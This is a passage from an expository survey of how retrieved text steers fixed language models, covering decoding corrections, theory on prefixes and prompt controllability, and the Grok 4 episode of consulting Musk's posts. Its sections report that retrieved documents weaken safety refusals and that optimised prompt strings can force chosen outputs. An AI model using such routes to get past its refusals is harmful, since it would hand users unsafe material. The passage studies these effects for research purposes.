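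NQ-Swap rewards a model for following the retrieved text even when the text is false. ClashEval counts this as an error because it tests whether the answer is true. Context-aware decoding helps a model follow the text but can't distinguish a true document from a false one. Newer models often adopt false passages even without it, so it is probably most useful when the document store is carefully maintained and the model ignores the retrieved text too often.

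The correction can also do harm when there is no conflict. Suppose the document and the training agree on an answer, which has a logit of 3.0 in both runs. The document also mentions another name, which raises that name's logit from 0.5 to 2.0. Ordinary decoding picks the right answer, 3.0 to 2.0. With α at 1, the other name wins, 3.5 to 3.0, because the method further raises any logit that the document raised. A better method would vary the correction with the situation instead of using a fixed α.

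*GRAD* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It also leaves the generator's weights fixed and adjusts its choice of each token, but it can add several small guidance terms instead of one. One term aims to provide the benefits of a larger model, another adapts the generator to a subject area, and a third counteracts the effect of a passage's position in the prompt. The method strengthens the terms that help with a given task and suppresses those that would hurt. Lee and colleagues report better accuracy on public benchmarks and in private settings where they had no labelled examples, with favourable response times. A developer can add a new objective as another term without retraining the main model.

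### Retrieval can weaken refusals

Models are also trained to refuse harmful questions. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that models often answer these questions when given retrieved encyclopedia articles, even though the articles contain no instruction to do so and don't openly conflict with the training.

An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. The retriever searched about 20 million paragraphs from English Wikipedia and returned the five that best matched each question. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. An and colleagues counted a set of retrieved paragraphs as harmful if at least one of the five contained a harmful answer to the question. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

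| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
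| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Eight of the eleven models became clearly less safe when given documents. Llama-3-8B's overall rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave unsafe answers rose from seven to all 16. The categories range from malware to political campaigning and tailored financial advice, so not every unsafe answer was dangerous.

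### Three possible causes

An and colleagues tested three explanations, starting with whether the retrieved documents were harmful. Unsafe answers were much more common when the retrieved set was harmful, though this may be partly due to the questions, since most of the harmful sets were about malware. But only 5.3% of the sets were harmful, and 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers followed harmless sets. Removing every harmful document from the store would therefore have left most of that model's unsafe answers in place.

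The second explanation was the model's own safety. Models that gave more unsafe answers without documents generally gave more with them too, and An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. This rule is useful for the less safe models, but it doesn't distinguish between the safest ones. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without retrieval, but 7.8%, 7.9% and 0.7% of the time with harmless documents. A developer has to test the models with retrieval switched on to find this difference.

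Third, they looked at how well each model uses documents. Gemma-7B seemed unaffected by retrieval, but it also refused 22.2% of a set of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents. It often just failed to find the relevant information. Other models relied on their own knowledge even when told to use only the documents. Given random, irrelevant documents, Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% of the harmless questions correctly. A model that does this could add unsafe material of its own. But this tendency can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% of those questions and its refusals weakened anyway.

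In individual answers, harmless text seemed to lead to unsafe output in two ways. Sometimes the model repurposed the information. For example, it turned a document about how police use GPS trackers to follow vehicles into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, the model added harmful details that were in neither the question nor the documents, and that it would have withheld without retrieval.

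An and colleagues suspect that safety training mostly covers direct questions, and that a request to compile an answer from sources looks like a different, more innocent task. Their results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the instruction changed along with the documents and either could have weakened the refusals. Asking the same harmful questions with the retrieval instruction and irrelevant documents would help separate the two effects. There is some evidence that the documents matter, since even one document changed the models' behaviour and adding more generally made it worse. The instruction's exact wording mattered little, since letting the models also use their own knowledge gave nearly the same results.

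All eleven models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may be quite different today. The direction of the effect also depends on what the retrieved text contains. Halloran's retrieved preference pairs, for example, made models refuse more.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

In July 2025, users saw that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up what Musk had written when they asked for its opinion on a contested question. Grok 4 could search the web and the social network X before answering, and the text it retrieved affected its answers in a way that xAI had not intended.

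In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reproduced this on the first attempt by asking Grok to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its displayed reasoning included the point that Musk's views could provide context, given his influence. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran several broader searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments.

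The news agency AFP also tested Grok and found that it referred to Musk only on certain questions, according to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*. In the same report, a researcher asked Grok whom it supported for mayor of New York. Grok reviewed polls, searched Musk's posts and found no recent mention of the election, but still said that one candidate's proposals could conflict with Musk's vision.

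In the system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, xAI told Grok to search for sources representing all sides of a controversial question but did not mention Musk's opinions. Willison guessed that the model had connected the facts that it was Grok, that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company.

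The retrieved text filled a gap in Grok's training more than it contradicted that training. Grok had no settled answer of its own, so it took one from the text, as other models did with passages about events after their training. Unlike those models, Grok wrote the search query itself. If a developer controls the standing instructions but lets the model search an open network, the developer has not chosen which texts will steer it, and anyone who can add text to what it searches can steer it, even unintentionally.

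xAI reported a second problem that shows how little intention it takes. Grok has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet. It found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI acknowledged that this led to undesirable results.

xAI dealt with both problems by adding text to the prompt. One new line told Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A second, which Willison also quotes, told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity or preferences, and to avoid searching in such cases. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to that line. Its statement gave no figures for how often Grok had consulted Musk's posts before or after the change. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI also said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", so it did not regard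 the new instructions as a complete solution.

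## What mathematics says about controlling a fixed model through its input

The experiments so far measured how retrieved text affected particular models. Other researchers have tried to prove what any input could do to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, while its weights stay fixed. Their results seem to conflict, because some prove that added text leaves certain steps of the computation unchanged, while others prove that the right input can make a fixed transformer compute almost anything.

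### How a prefix changes attention

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention combines information from different tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. To update token i, an attention head calculates a score s_ij for every token j it can read, and turns the scores into weights:

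A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ exp(s_ir), summed over all those tokens r

The weights add up to 1. Each token also has a value vector, and the head's output is the weighted average of these vectors. The scores and value vectors come from multiplying the tokens' vectors by matrices that training has set.

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) analyzes prefix-tuning, in which a developer trains extra vectors and inserts them before the input at every layer. Any text placed before a query has an equivalent prefix, so retrieved text in that position can't do anything that a prefix can't.

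Suppose the prefix is a single vector with score s_i0. It adds one term to the denominator and leaves the numerators of the other tokens alone:

A′_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i0) + Σ exp(s_ir)) = A_ij × (1 − A′_i0)

If two tokens have attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the prefix takes half of the total, their weights fall to 0.35 and 0.15. The ratio is still 7 to 3, and no prefix can change it in that layer. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the scores. Raising the second token's score by 1.69 relative to the first would change the original weights to 0.3 and 0.7.

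The head's output becomes

A′_i0 × v + (1 − A′_i0) × (old output)

where v is the prefix's value vector. The prefix therefore pulls the output toward v, which is the same for every input. The input affects only the strength of the pull. (This is a weighted average, like the one that kept the refund agent within the range set by its store, but inside a single layer.) A longer prefix supplies several vectors to pull toward. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, however, the weights on these vectors hardly varied with the input.

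### Old skills and new ones

Petrov and colleagues tested what this means for learning by training small transformers on simple tasks with short lists of digits, then trying to teach them other tasks. The table gives the percentage of lists the models got exactly right.

| What the model had learned | Target task | Changing the weights | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 85 | 0 |
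| Four tasks, with no sign of which one to do | Any one of the four | high | 90–98 |
| The same four tasks | Sorting, then adding one to each digit | – | 93 |
| The same four tasks | Replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs | 92 | 0–1 |

The model in the first row had one layer and one attention head, which had learned to give the smallest digits the most weight. Sorting in descending order requires the opposite, so the prefix failed completely. The model in the second row already had heads for every task. Before prefix-tuning, it performed one of the four tasks at random, and the prefix pushed it toward one of them.

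The third task was new, but the model could do it by combining sorting and adding. Counting repeated digits required a skill it had not learned. On that task, a version of LoRA with the same number of trainable parameters as a 12-vector prefix reached 92%, so the prefix did not fail simply because it was small.

If large models behave in the same way, retrieved text can select and combine skills the model already has, but can't supply a missing one. One advantage is that deleting the prefix restores the original behaviour, whereas the model fine-tuned on descending order could no longer sort in ascending order. Petrov and colleagues argue that if prompts can only bring out existing skills, then a prompt that makes a model behave harmfully shows that safety training hid the harmful skill without removing it.

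It is harder to say what counts as a new skill for a large model, whose training covered far more than four tasks. It may have learned how to work out a rule from examples. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how far their results apply to large models.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives another example of how earlier training restricts what a prompt can do. A model learns to predict flips of coins whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A developer then wants to use it on coins of only two kinds. If these are equally common and land on heads 20% or 80% of the time, the ideal probability of another head is 0.68 after one head and 0.80 after ten in a row. The ideal predictor for the original coins gives 0.67 and 0.92. Putting two heads and two tails before the real flips lowers the second figure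 to 0.81, but it also lowers the first to 0.57. No sequence of flips fixes both, because flips can only make the model more or less sure of a single value, and this task has two possible values. Trained vectors did better than flips but did not fully solve the problem. Fine-tuning is more flexible because it can change how the model updates its predictions.

### How depth weakens the limit

The fixed ratio applies within one layer. The prefix shifts the vectors that the first layer passes on, so the second layer calculates different scores from them. In a simplified case with no MLP between the layers, Petrov and colleagues show that the new score between tokens i and j is

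aᵢaⱼ⟨μ, μ⟩ + aⱼ(1 − aᵢ)⟨tᵢ, μ⟩ + aᵢ(1 − aⱼ)⟨μ, tⱼ⟩ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ)⟨tᵢ, tⱼ⟩

Here aᵢ is the prefix's share of token i's attention in the first layer, μ is the prefix's value vector, and tᵢ is the first layer's output for token i without a prefix. The angle brackets stand for the score the second layer's matrices give to a pair of vectors.

The third term lets the prefix raise the weight of a whole class of tokens, such as all the large digits, so the ratio of 7's weight to 3's can now change. But only the last term compares the two tokens' vectors. The prefix can scale this term down but can't otherwise change it, whereas fine-tuning can change the comparison itself. Counting repeated digits depends on such comparisons, because the model has to find other copies of the same digit.

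The MLPs and further layers complicate the effects, and a fixed attention ratio may not be the main reason prefixes fail in real models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes changed the attention patterns of large models considerably, especially when the prefix was long relative to the input, but still performed badly. Petrov and colleagues' LoRA test also suggests this, because the model learned to count even though LoRA changed only the MLPs and left the attention matrices alone.

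### Transformers that a prompt can fully control

Four months later, in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) published a result that seems to contradict their earlier one. They designed a single attention head that, given the right prefix, can approximate any continuous function on vectors of length 1 as closely as desired. The length restriction is mild because transformers normally rescale their vectors to a standard length.

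Each prefix vector stores a location and the value the function should have there. For each input, the head gives the most weight to the prefix vectors with the nearest locations and outputs a weighted average of the stored values. The prefix is in effect a lookup table, with attention filling in the gaps between entries, and a longer prefix makes the table finer. This is compatible with the 2023 result because the head never has to compare one input token with another. For functions that depend on a whole sequence of tokens, Petrov and colleagues add layers with fixed weights designed to combine information across tokens.

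The theorem proves that there is some transformer that can compute any function when given the right prefix, but a developer needs to know whether such a prefix exists for one particular transformer. Petrov and colleagues chose their model's weights by hand, and they consider it very unlikely that ordinary training would produce the weights they used for sequences. Their 2023 study gives an extreme counterexample, a model in which one matrix of every MLP contains only zeros. All information about the input is lost there, so no prefix can help. Gemma 3-4B is a less extreme case. It failed most of the hard household tasks even with relevant examples in its context, which shows that a given model may be unable to use text that would help another.

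*Ask, and it shall be given*, presented at a 2025 conference, similarly proves that there is a transformer of fixed size that can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. Again, the theorem does not show that every transformer can do this.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth ones, given the right prompt. They find the prompt by solving a system of linear equations, and the network again averages stored values near the input. However, the prompt consists of freely chosen vectors that, in general, no text produces. The network is also a single layer, so the proof doesn't cover a language model with dozens of trained layers.

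Proving that a suitable prefix exists also doesn't show that it is short enough to be practical. In the 2024 proof, the prefix length guaranteed to suffice grows as ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²) as the error ε shrinks, where m is the dimension of the input space. The number of weights needed when training a network typically grows as ε^−m. For m = 8, halving the error multiplies the prefix length by about 10¹¹⁴ and the number of weights by 256. The proof gives only an upper bound on the prefix length needed, and Hsu and Lai's construction is far more efficient, although it may need vectors with very large entries.

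For ordinary text, a counting argument gives a limit that applies to every model. Suppose a fixed instruction must determine a one-token reply to each possible one-token query. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^V possible tables of replies but only Vⁿ instructions of n tokens. To be able to specify any table, the instruction must therefore have at least V tokens, which is 32,000 for the first LLaMA models. Retrieval avoids this limit by picking a different text for each query. The store as a whole can hold the table, and retrieval only has to find one text per query that produces the right reply.

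### Which outputs some prompt can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied this problem with control theory, the branch of engineering for steering a system toward a desired state. They start with text the developer can't change, such as a user's query, and add a prompt of at most k tokens before it. The reachable set is every output that at least one such prompt can produce.

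They prove a limit for a single attention layer. Without a prompt, the fixed text produces some output, and part of that output may point in a different direction from the desired one. The prompt has to cancel this part. If its length for any token is greater than

k × γ

then no prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output. The number γ depends on the fixed text, the size of the layer's matrices and the largest vector a prompt token can have. For example, if the unwanted part has length 6 and γ is 0.5, prompts of up to 11 tokens can't work. A prompt of 12 tokens might or might not. Longer prompts can cancel more, so the theorem rules out fewer outputs as k grows.

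Bhargava and colleagues then ran experiments on complete models. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a target for the next token, and searched for a prompt of up to 10 tokens that made the target the most likely output.

| Target token | Share reachable |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | at least 97% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model considered most likely | at least 85% |
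| A token picked at random from the likelihood ranking (Falcon-7B) | 46% |

The first two rows hold for all three models tested, Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely next tokens the most likely. The true shares could be higher, because a search can fail even when a working prompt exists.

These figures overstate what a retriever can do with readable text. The search tried many replacements for each token, using the model's gradients to suggest them for longer prompts, and could settle on a meaningless string. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁸ strings of ten tokens. A store with a million passages offers only a million choices, and people wrote those passages for readers, not to exploit the quirks of one network. The search also started over for each passage and target, so a string that worked once may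 not work on the next query.

The target was also only one token long. Getting a model to begin with "No" is much easier than getting it to write a whole correct answer, although the first token can determine whether a model refuses. In one respect the test was harder than retrieval, because retrieved passages can be hundreds of times longer than ten tokens and can contain the desired answer.

### Measuring control by sampling

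An output that one strange string can produce may never occur in normal use. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the reachable set by drawing inputs at random, running the model and recording which outcomes occur. It defines a model as controllable over a set of outcomes if the model can reach all of them from every starting prompt, not just from one.

Their main theorem gives the number of samples needed. With N possible outcomes,

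samples ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and at least N in total, are enough to observe every outcome that has a probability of p or more, with confidence 1 − δ. Suppose the refund agent can approve a request, refuse it or pass it to a manager. To be 95% sure of seeing every outcome that occurs at least 2% of the time, a developer needs 203 trials. The formula requires no knowledge of how the model works. The developer could draw the inputs from the store, and so measure control with the texts the agent will actually read.

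If the agent never refuses in those 203 trials, the chance of refusal on inputs of that kind is probably below 2%. A rare text could still make it refuse, and the formula doesn't provide a way to find one.

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to language models and image generators and found them rarely controllable, even on simple tasks. The results varied widely with the model, the task and the experimental set-up. This is compatible with Bhargava and colleagues' high figures, because those come from searching for the best string for one starting text at a time.

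### In-context learning as gradient descent

Some theorists explain in-context learning as a hidden form of training. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If a model did something equivalent while processing examples, retrieval would in effect fine-tune it temporarily for each query.

In one simple case the two are identical. Suppose a model predicts y = w × x, starting from w = 0, and has two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4). One gradient step of size 0.1 changes w by

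0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1

so the prediction for x = 3 becomes 3. An attention layer can get the same result without changing w:

0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 3

The products 1 × 3 and 2 × 3 compare each example with the query, as attention scores do, and 2 and 4 act as the values. Further layers can take more steps toward the correct answer, 6. This works for linear attention, which leaves out the exponentials, and only with particular weights.

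Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that real language models don't learn in context this way. In a well-known version of the construction, more than 99.99% of the numbers in two of the attention matrices would have to be zero, which is far from true of LLaMA. Experiments supporting the gradient-descent account often used transformers trained on regression problems, not ordinary text. The order of the examples affects a language model but not gradient descent on all the examples at once, although this doesn't rule out gradient descent on one example at a time, where order does matter. Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B, and found that the two changed the model's output probabilities differently.

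Context changes the vector that attention passes to the MLP. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a rank-one change to the MLP's first weight matrix, like the smallest possible LoRA, would have the same effect without the context. The proof doesn't depend on special weights. As an example with single numbers in place of vectors and matrices, if the weight is 3 and context changes the input from 2 to 2.5, the output is 7.5. Without the context, a weight of 3.75 would give the same output.

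However, the change differs for each token. If context moves another token's input from 4 to 4.2, the equivalent weight is 3.15. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the design of Google's Gemma models, but notes that the result doesn't provide one update that could replace the context for every query. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces a single set of weights for all queries.

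Dherin and colleagues also write these changes as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any sequence of changes can take this form, given a suitable error to minimise. The equivalence holds even for a network with random weights, so it can't by itself show that a model is learning a task. They recover gradient descent on a real prediction error only in the linear case. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) generalises the theorem but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

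A related result concerns examples that carry a reward, as Memento's cases do. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) shows that attention can weight such examples by reward, as a basic reinforcement learning algorithm does. This correspondence is also exact only in a simplified model.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, apply the idea to retrieval. Their simplified system predicts

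y = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂

where x₁ describes the query and x₂ the retrieved material. They prove that one layer of linear attention, given solved examples, can reproduce the effect of one gradient step on both matrices. A layer they trained on such problems behaved almost exactly like the construction. When they added nonlinear parts and used real data, the match remained close on bicycle rentals, where the measurements were fairly evenly spread, but got worse on Californian house prices, where a few extreme values dominated. Li and colleagues say explicitly that they don't think language models literally perform gradient descent as they process retrieved text.

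Li and colleagues use the theory to design a practical method. A small network takes a few solved examples with their retrieved documents and predicts how gradient descent would adjust a set of LoRA matrices. This improved results on seven question-answering benchmarks compared with using the same LoRA matrices for every task, and came close to real training with much less computation per query. They call the language model frozen, but the LoRA matrices change how it calculates attention scores, so they can alter the ratios that a prefix leaves fixed within a layer. The improvement is therefore evidence for combining retrieval with small weight changes, not for steering through text alone.
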